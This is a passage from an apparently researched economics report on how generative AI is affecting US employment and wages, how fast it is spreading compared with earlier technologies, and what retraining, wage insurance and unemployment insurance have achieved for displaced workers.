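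National data show little aggregate effect so far. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. But official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked appears in neither group. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

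In a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), 78% of American firms were using AI. Executives said it had made little difference to employment so far, but expected it to reduce headcount by 1.2% over the next three years.

Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that openings have declined faster in fields where AI can replace workers. But SIEPR cites data from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, partly because AI makes them easier to write and some employers post jobs they have little intention of filling.

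Some widely quoted indicators cannot show whether AI is displacing workers. The OECD, for example, publishes an index of how fast employers are hiring people with AI skills compared with all workers. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) point out that this index rises if AI hiring speeds up or if other hiring slows down. A recession could therefore raise the index and reduce employment without AI displacing anyone. Across 24 European countries, a higher index went with slightly slower employment growth, but the difference was much smaller than the data could reliably detect.

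### Why studies of pay disagree

The strongest recent claim that low-paid workers have lost most concerns wages, and comes from economists at Apollo Global Management, a large investment company. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 11 occupations in which people use Claude for at least half of the tasks with 310 others. They found no significant effect on employment, but estimated that average real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in the 11 exposed occupations between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025. This is the total difference between the two periods, not an annual one. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) puts the total loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers in these occupations.

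Edlich and Slok divided occupations into quarters by pay and found a gap of 10.7 points in the lowest-paid quarter, smaller and less certain gaps in the two middle quarters, and no significant gap in the highest. The gap for service workers was 24.3 points, but Edlich and Slok warn that this figure comes from a small subsample. If these results are right, the claim that low-wage workers are affected first holds for pay but not for employment.

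There are good reasons to doubt them. Edlich and Slok also list how much employment and average real pay changed between 2022 and 2024 in each exposed occupation.

| Occupation | Employment | Real pay |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Market research analysts | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Database architects | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Software testers | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Medical records specialists | +0.1% | +2.1% |
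| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical) | −0.5% | −1.3% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −11.5% | −1.5% |
| Statistical assistants | −12.1% | −5.4% |
| Data entry keyers | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Computer programmers | −17.2% | −6.1% |

Real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in these 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of 1.3 points. Most of the 6.7-point gap must therefore come from 2025 or from differences that arose before 2022. That larger gap also depends heavily on where Edlich and Slok draw the line between exposed and other occupations. If an occupation counts as exposed when people use Claude for at least 40% of its tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.9 points. With a threshold of 60%, it is 1.7 points and no longer statistically significant.

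Medical transcriptionists are the only service workers among the 11 occupations, according to the official job codes, so the 24.3-point figure describes one small occupation. It is not evidence about waiters and childcare workers, whom Edlich and Slok give as examples of service workers. The result for the lowest-paid quarter could also reflect the shortage of in-person workers after the pandemic. Hotel desk clerks, for example, use little AI, and their real pay rose by 6.8% between 2022 and 2024. Data entry keyers' real pay also rose, but by less.

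A more careful study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also finds an effect on pay, but in a different part of the labour market. It covers knowledge industries such as finance and professional services, and compares occupations within the same industry or firm, adjusting for remote work and for changes in the official job categories. By 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations (at the 90th percentile) was 4.9% lower, relative to barely exposed ones (at the 10th), than it would otherwise have been. Advertised pay was 8.7% lower by 2026. The study detected no change in employment by 2025.

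The reduction in starting pay was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no significant effect for senior positions. Starting pay fell for juniors over 40 as well as for young ones. The share of workers in exposed jobs who moved to a new employer each year also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the earlier rate. Azar and colleagues infer that these workers have fewer alternatives, which lets employers pay them less.

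The payroll study found little of this. Base pay followed similar trends at every level of exposure, and young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment.

The results may differ partly because the studies define pay differently. ADP's payroll figures leave out commissions, tips and bonuses, while the government survey behind both the Apollo estimates and Azar's 4.9% includes commissions and tips. ADP's clients are also mostly larger firms, which may be slower to cut pay.

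A change in who holds the jobs can also hide a fall in pay. If a department has 20 juniors on $50,000 and 80 seniors on $100,000, average pay is $90,000. If the firm stops replacing juniors until only 10 are left, the average rises to about $94,400, although nobody has had a raise. Even if everyone's pay were then cut by 3%, the average would still be about $91,600. The payroll study avoids most of this problem by following new recruits and continuing staff separately, but Apollo's averages for whole occupations do not. Azar and colleagues found that changes in workers' education, experience and demographic characteristics did not explain the lower pay.

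The results on starting pay still conflict. Azar and colleagues' main measure is partly estimated by Revelio Labs from the job title, employer, location and other details, but their figures for advertised pay do not have this weakness. It is fairly likely that AI has held down pay for junior office jobs, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### How the four orders fit the data

Cleaning, cooking and care work are among the least exposed occupations, and young people's employment in that part of the labour market has grown. The employment data therefore do not support the view that the lowest-paid occupations are automated first, though some low-paid job losses may be hard to see. Diane Gherson, a former head of human resources at IBM, told The Next Web that companies are quietly hiring fewer people into lower-wage jobs with high turnover. The Apollo results concern low-paid office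 workers, who are a small part of the low-wage workforce.

Job losses are clearer in middle-paid office work. Between 2022 and 2024, employment fell by about 5% among secretaries, 6% among bookkeeping clerks and 14% among typists, according to Edlich and Slok's figures. But these occupations were shrinking long before ChatGPT, and it is unclear how much language models have sped up their decline.

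The best-paid occupations are highly exposed but show few signs of displacement. Over the same two years, employment rose by about 6% among lawyers, 8% among software developers and 10% among management consultants. Computer programmers are the main exception, though some of their work may have passed to people with the title of developer. Azar and colleagues also found no significant loss of starting pay among senior staff, which is further evidence against the best-paid being displaced first.

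New entrants to exposed occupations have lost the most ground relative to other workers, whether the main cause is AI or remote work. Young people in other occupations have done well. Non-graduates in exposed jobs have also lost ground. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers as old as 30, which suggests that a few years' experience protects people in these jobs less than it protects graduates.

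## How fast the present transition is compared with earlier ones

How fast the AI transition is depends on what one measures. It looks unusually fast if one compares young workers in exposed occupations, who have fallen behind in less than four years, with British handloom weaving, which took about thirty years to shrink from its peak to almost nothing. So far AI's abilities have changed much faster than its use at work, and the mix of occupations has changed slowest of all.

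### How fast AI has improved

Researchers usually track AI's abilities by its score on a fixed set of problems. On SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to an earlier version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. By late 2025, AI could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks. By comparison, the power loom took about twenty years to go from barely faster than a handloom to many times faster.

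These scores are an imperfect guide to jobs, because a test needs answers that somebody can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. For now, the evidence of rapid progress is stronger for work like data entry, where mistakes are easy to find, than for work where people disagree about what a good result is.

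### How many workers and firms use it

In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a regular national survey. Surveys of firms give very different figures.

| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 |
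| Working hours in which people use it | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that do so | 40.7% | Six-survey average to October 2026 |
| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |

The two figures for firms come from a Census Bureau survey, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Ramp figure appears in Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) and covers only businesses whose payments Ramp can see. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as a figure for all businesses, which is too broad.

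Most of the remaining disagreement comes from which firms are counted and how they are weighted. Allen (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in the Census survey for winter 2025–26 used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The 78% figure comes from senior executives, who may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

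It is unclear how fast AI use is growing. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, then fell back in August. The fall could be due to sampling error or the summer holidays, but it leaves no clear growth over the nine months. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in roughly the same period. Later figures may be harder to compare because an executive order in October 2026 led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions.

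Use is also limited within most occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call it "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half, according to a St. Louis Fed summary. Like the medical secretaries described earlier, clerical workers as a group use AI less than their exposure scores predict. If the obstacles are temporary, much of the effect of language models on clerical work may still be to come.

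### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. The table compares American and British milestones, using estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts for steam and Paul David for electricity.

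| Technology | Starting point | Milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Largest boost to productivity growth, 1850–1870 | 80–100 |
| Electricity, US factories | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | Half of mechanical power, about 1920 | Almost 40 |
| Personal computers, US | IBM PC, 1981 | Productivity growth picks up, mid-1990s | About 15 |
| Generative AI, US | ChatGPT, 2022 | 40% of workers use it, 2025 | About 3 |

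AI's milestone is the easiest to reach, because people can use a technology long before it makes the economy much more productive. It is fairer to compare how long AI and computers took to reach the same level of use. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. If the tracker counts from the releases of ChatGPT and the IBM PC, AI took about three and a half years and computers took ten or eleven.

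However, AI's lead depends on the starting dates. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the first usable products, which it identifies as the mass-market computers of 1977 and OpenAI's GPT-2 model of February 2019. From those dates, AI took about seven years and computers about fifteen, so AI spread roughly twice as fast rather than three times as fast.

Generative AI was also easier to start using, because an office worker in 2022 needed only a web browser, while one in 1981 needed an expensive new computer. But installing equipment was only part of the delay in earlier transitions. Many factory owners first used electricity to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Firms that use a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings may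 be at a similar early stage.

### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

A simple way to measure occupational change is to compare each occupation's share of employment at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ |s₂ − s₁|

where s₁ and s₂ are an occupation's shares at the start and end. If clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17% and carers rise from 10% to 13%, D is 3%. That is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

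The Budget Lab at Yale looked for signs of AI's effect by comparing how fast the mix of occupations is changing with how fast it changed in earlier periods. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that the lab found broad stability in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Brookings review reports that the mix has changed at a similar pace to the years after 1984, when office computers were spreading, and after 1996, when businesses began to use the internet. It finds no acceleration since ChatGPT's release.

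The internet period is a low bar for comparison because most of it was exceptionally calm. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period back to 1880. A Brookings review shows faster change between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but slower change than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when people were leaving farms for factories and then offices. The pandemic accounts for some of the recent change.

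Deming and colleagues also found that job polarization had stopped. Well-paid occupations have gained workers, low- and middle-paid ones have lost them, and low-paid service jobs have stopped growing. This partly supports the low-wage-first case, though changes in retail account for much of the shift. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, according to Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), and most of that decline came before language models were widely used.

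Measures of the occupational mix would also miss much of what the payroll data show. If a firm hires fewer junior accountants and keeps more senior ones, the number of accountants may not change. A stable mix is good evidence against mass displacement, but new entrants could still be doing badly.

### Half of all jobs, in one year or over decades

The White House's *Technology and Innovation* uses a thought experiment to explain why pace matters. If an innovation made half of all jobs obsolete next year, the economy might eventually return to full employment, but that could take decades, while workers retrained or retired and younger people prepared for different jobs. If the same jobs became obsolete over many decades, mass unemployment would be much less likely.

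Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, evenly spread by age, who each work for 40 years. Every year 25 of them retire and 25 newcomers replace them. Over T years, half of the 1,000 jobs become obsolete, employers create 500 jobs of other kinds, and nobody new enters the shrinking occupations. If T is at most 20, retirement accounts for 25 × T of the lost jobs, and 500 − 25 × T experienced workers have to change occupations.

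| Time taken | Experienced workers who must move | Newcomers who must start in other work | New places needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| 5 years | 375 | 125 | 100 |
| 10 years | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| 20 years | 0 | 500 | 25 |

In every case, 500 people end up in work different from their own former jobs or those of the people they replaced. Over 20 years, all of them are newcomers who can prepare for other work. Over one year, nearly all are people with experience in work that no longer exists, who can lose a lot, as older telephone operators did. Gaur finds a compatible result in the career-path model, where automation affects relative pay less when newcomers can choose different first jobs.

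By the same arithmetic, employers can shrink an occupation by up to about 2.5% a year just by not replacing people who retire. The next table converts employment figures for occupations discussed in earlier sections to average yearly rates of change.

| Work | Period | Average decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers, US | 2016–2025 | 1.4% |
| Farm work as a share of employment, US | 1870–2015 | 2.2% |
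| Customer service representatives, US | 2022–2024 | 2.7% |
| Data entry keyers, US | 2022–2024 | 7.3% |
| Handloom weavers, Britain | 1831–1850 | 9.0% |
| Computer programmers, US | 2022–2024 | 9.0% |
| Telemarketers, US | 2019–2024 | 13.3% |

The number of cashiers, the low-paid workers forecasters mentioned most often, has fallen more slowly than it could have through retirement alone. The fastest recent declines are in telephone and office work. About 510 of every 1,000 telemarketing jobs that existed in 2019 were gone five years later, and retirement would have accounted for only 125 of those losses. The rates that cover just two years are less reliable than the others.

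The calculation's most important omission is ordinary turnover. On the official projections described earlier, about 17% of cashiers leave each year. Shops could therefore cut these jobs almost seven times as fast as the limit without dismissing anyone, though turnover protects workers only if they have other jobs to go to.

Occupations also differ in the ages of their workers, and those with older workers have more retirements. The farm figure is a share of employment, so it overstates how fast the number of farm workers fell. If the workforce grows by 1.5% a year and the farm share falls by 2.2% a year, the number of farm workers falls by only about 0.7% a year. National averages also don't show sudden local losses, such as when a town's only call centre closes.

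The biggest simplification may be that new jobs appear immediately. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation. If machines displace a share g of all jobs each year and an equal number of new jobs follows k years later, the economy is short of

g × k

jobs for as long as the process continues. With a delay of five years, displacement of 0.5% a year leaves a shortage of 2.5% of jobs, and displacement of 3% a year leaves a shortage of 15%. The long-run total is in balance in both cases.

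A slow transition can still do damage. *Technology and Innovation* notes that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 in work had declined slowly but steadily since the 1950s, as employment shifted from manufacturing to services.

### Productivity as a check

If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be growing noticeably faster. The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI saved workers 2.1% of all working hours in August 2026. Even if workers had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, compared with more than one point in the computer-driven upturn of the mid-1990s.

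The time that AI saves may not increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that 51.8% of workers in South Korea used generative AI and that it cut their working time by 3.8%. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, mainly because they used the time to take things easier at work. This benefits them, but it gives employers little reason to cut staff until managers notice the time saved.

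Executives report equally small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of firms in the Census survey said AI had increased their employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Both shares were slightly lower than two years earlier, even though many more firms were using AI.

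### Whether the pace will pick up

Researchers who expect general AI (systems that can do almost any mental task as well as people) within a few years have a good reason to doubt that it will spread as slowly as earlier technologies. Electricity and computers spread slowly because people had to redesign their work around them. An AI system that could read a company's files, join its meetings and learn a job as a new employee does would require much less redesign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that firms might make little use of weaker systems, which take a lot of effort to integrate, and then quickly automate a great deal of work once better ones arrive. If AI also speeds up AI research, those better systems could come soon.

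Dario Amodei has forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear in five years. That would be a decline of about 13% a year, the same rate telemarketing has just experienced, but it would affect far more workers.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects are limited by how fast people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in areas where mistakes can endanger people. They do not regard these limits as fixed, and want to reform institutions so that useful changes can happen faster.

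The evidence since 2022 fits their account better. After almost four years, people use generative AI in about a twentieth of working hours, and the mix of occupations is changing no faster than it did in the 1980s. But Aschenbrenner's argument also implies shallow use until more capable systems arrive, so a sudden acceleration is still possible.

The limits that Kapoor and colleagues describe are also much stronger in some occupations than in others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and licensed doctors before software can make a diagnosis. A company that wants software to answer billing questions can often buy it ready-made, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. Slow institutions may therefore protect well-paid professionals for longer than clerks and call-centre staff, even where exposure scores are similar.

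*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly firms automate and how this affects the demand for labour. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths, mostly in office support, sales and transport. Like McKinsey's 2023 forecast, the estimate includes declines with causes other than automation, but it adds to the evidence that low-paid workers could bear most of the losses even if AI is better at the work of people who earn more.

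## What a lost job costs and what retraining and income support have achieved

Job turnover is normally high, and many people who lose a job suffer little lasting harm, as Davis and von Wachter (2011) note in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*. The losses are much larger for people who lose a steady job they have held for years when their employer suddenly cuts a large part of its staff. Fast automation could cause such layoffs among clerks or call-centre workers.

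Davis and von Wachter measured such losses using Social Security records. They compared men aged 50 or under who left a firm when it shrank by 30% or more with similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left had worked at the firm for at least three years, and each firm had 50 or more employees.

| Loss of earnings | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
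| 10 to 20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

To add up the losses over 20 years, they counted later years for less:

total loss = Σ (loss in year s) / 1.05^(s − 1)

The total came to 1.4 years of the man's previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $40,000 a year, that is $56,000 or $112,000.

These figures describe only about a third of male employees in that age range, and they may be somewhat too high because the comparison group left out men who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs. Losses tend to rise with time in the job. A cashier with a year at a shop would probably lose a smaller share of future earnings than a machine operator with twenty years at one factory, though the cashier may find it harder to pay the next month's rent. Job loss also affects families. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The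 Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* cites a Canadian study in which children whose fathers lost a job earned 9% less as young adults.

### Places that recovered without their workers

The best-studied recent case of many similar jobs disappearing together is the China shock, the surge in Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing in the 1990s and 2000s. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares local labour markets whose industries competed heavily with these imports to those whose industries did not. The surge levelled off in 2010, but the exposed areas still had lower employment and income per person in 2019. Other industries replaced few of the lost factory jobs, few people moved away, and earnings fell most for low-wage workers. Average real incomes probably fell in many areas, even after accounting for cheaper goods.

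A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers as well as places. It found that after 2010 the exposed areas gained more jobs than they had lost, but the people who had worked in the factories mostly did not recover. The new jobs were largely in industries that pay less, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, and many went to young people and immigrants taking their first American job. Former factory workers became more likely to have no job or a worse-paid one, and less likely to move to another area. Those without degrees and those who had earned the least adjusted worst. Telephone operators had a similar experience in the 1920s and 1930s.

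AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that many people have misread the research on the China shock. That research, like the robot estimates described earlier, compares places and does not count jobs lost nationally. Imports, unlike office software, closed whole factories in towns with few other employers.

### Who would find it hardest to adjust

Exposure scores do not show how well workers would cope if they lost their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 96% of American workers. They combined four things: the typical worker's savings, how well the occupation's skills match those of other large or growing occupations, how densely employed the areas are where its workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. An occupation's score is

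(savings + skills + density − age) / 4

where each item is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Manning and Aguirre then turned the scores into percentiles. Because the weights are equal, an occupation whose workers have unusually large savings but are unusually old can come out as average.

More exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity.

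| Highly exposed occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

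The 6.1 million workers are in only ten occupations, and more than two thirds of them are general office clerks or secretaries. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. The total depends on the cutoff, since receptionists narrowly miss it and would add almost a million. Unlike the factory workers hurt by imports, these workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of employment in 90% of metropolitan and smaller urban areas, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals.

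The people displaced first are therefore not necessarily the ones hurt most. A worker's expected loss is the chance of displacement multiplied by the cost if it happens. Suppose a financial analyst on $100,000 has a 10% chance of losing the job and would lose half a year's pay in total, while a secretary on $46,000 has a 5% chance but would lose 1.4 years' pay. The analyst's expected loss is $5,000, or 5% of a year's pay, and the secretary's is $3,220, or 7%. A government that cares about hardship might reasonably help secretaries first, even if analysts lose their jobs sooner.

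It is less certain that better-educated workers lose less. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which wages fell by 20% for displaced graduates but only 3% for displaced high-school dropouts, and Swedish research that found smaller losses among the better educated. Nobody has yet tested the index on people who lost jobs to AI. The index also counts a young workforce as an advantage, although new entrants have fared worst in exposed occupations so far.

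Low-paid manual workers are easy to overlook because language models threaten their jobs less. About 36 million Americans are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and some 30 million of them work outside the most exposed occupations. If robots improved quickly, many of these workers would have little to fall back on.

### General retraining grants

The main US retraining programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Local offices help people look for work and pay for some to take courses, usually up to several thousand dollars. Low-wage workers take part, since more than half of trainees come through a branch that gives priority to people on benefits or low incomes. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common occupations among trainees from AI-exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

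Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. In an earlier version, which covered 2012 to 2023, trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who trained for other work. This suggests that teaching clerks to work with AI may be less useful than helping them leave clerical work.

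A gain of $12,000 a year looks too large for a course that may have cost less than that. People who sign up for training may be more determined than those who only want help with a job search, and matching on past earnings and education cannot fully remove that difference. The study also follows earnings for only three quarters after the programme, and its earlier version had sufficiently complete occupation records for only about a fifth of trainees.

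*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) gives a much less favourable account, based on 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. The programme rarely moved people into work with fewer routine tasks, and many returned to their old field. Where pay rose, it may have done so because people typically enter such programmes when their earnings are unusually low. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the programme funded only about 1.7 million courses between 2012 and 2023, so most of the 23 million records must concern people who got lighter help. The study is also limited by gaps in the records, and could score 63.5% of participants in North Carolina but only 1% in New Hampshire.

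A randomised trial is more convincing than either. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) describes one that assigned people in 28 local areas to different levels of service under the programme's predecessor. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Some people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, which would hide part of any benefit. General retraining grants already operate nationally and could take many more people, but they probably have only a modest effect on earnings.

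### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 to 2022 the United States had a separate and more generous programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs because of imports. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as they stayed in training.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) tested whether retraining aid raised the earnings of workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Officials decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some were more lenient than others, so similar workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Over ten years, workers whose claims succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Participants were mostly former factory workers. Many had no more than a high-school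 education, but they had typically held steady jobs with fair pay rather than low-wage jobs.

The programme was expensive per person, spending $9.2 billion on 341,311 people between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. It stayed small even after the 2008 recession, helping no more than about 200,000 people a year. Officials had to investigate every workplace to decide whether imports had caused the layoffs, and they would find it even harder to decide whether AI had.

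### Wage insurance

Workers aged 50 or over in the same programme could choose wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If w₀ is the old yearly wage and w the new one, the worker's income is

w + 0.5 × (w₀ − w)

Someone who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job would therefore receive another $5,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years, totaled at most $10,000, and stopped if the new job paid more than $50,000.

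*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To remove that effect, the study made the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied unsuccessfully for trade assistance. The data covered 76,500 workers.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years because ineligible workers eventually found work too. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than those who narrowly missed the age limit, who had earned about $69,000. Eligible workers did not end up in worse jobs, but they were no more likely to change industry or relocate. Wage insurance seems to get people back to work sooner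 without moving them into growing occupations.

Nearly half of the estimated effect comes from the adjustment for disability benefits. Among workers whose firms qualified, employment two years after the layoff was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. Among workers whose firms did not qualify, it was 7.7 points lower. Hyman, Kovak and Leive add the two figures to get an effect of about 17 points. If disability rules affected the two groups differently, the true effect could be nearer 9 points.

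Even on the lower estimate, the programme paid for itself. It cost roughly $3,100 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed, while extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits were worth about $10,800 to the government on the main estimate. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects, which would make wage insurance much better value.

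The benefits of wage insurance did not differ noticeably by education, sex or race. However, the people studied had held steady jobs and earned $45,000 a year on average. Wage insurance would offer little to workers already on the minimum wage, because they can hardly take a lower one.

### Training for a particular industry

The strongest evidence for training low-wage workers comes from programmes that work with local employers to prepare people for jobs in one industry, such as computer support or health care. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third after training. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than more people working, and in several programmes they lasted for years.

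One of the four, WorkAdvance, enrolled about 2,600 people with low incomes in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio and cost between $5,000 and $7,000 per person. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of training and a six-month internship, cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half of that.

These programmes usually required applicants to pass reading and maths tests and show that they were motivated, so the results do not show what the training would do for the people turned away. Each programme also depended on experienced staff and on employers' trust in its graduates, which takes years to build. A region needs only a limited number of new computer technicians, and some of the entry-level office and technology jobs that these programmes lead to are now highly exposed to AI.

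### Unemployment insurance and short-time work

Unemployment insurance does more to protect people while they search than to improve the job they find. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study in which nine more weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, and a German one in which longer benefits lowered it. In the United States, three months of benefits cost about $5,000 per person, and benefits normally last up to six months.

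Unemployment insurance can also expand quickly. In spring 2020, American states were paying more than 20 million people within weeks, although many applicants waited much longer. Low-wage workers benefit least from the ordinary system. States require a minimum amount of recent earnings and usually refuse people who quit. Those who qualify may find that around half of a low wage doesn't cover basic costs. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week, partly because many states' computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's pay. Most recipients then got more than they had earned at work.

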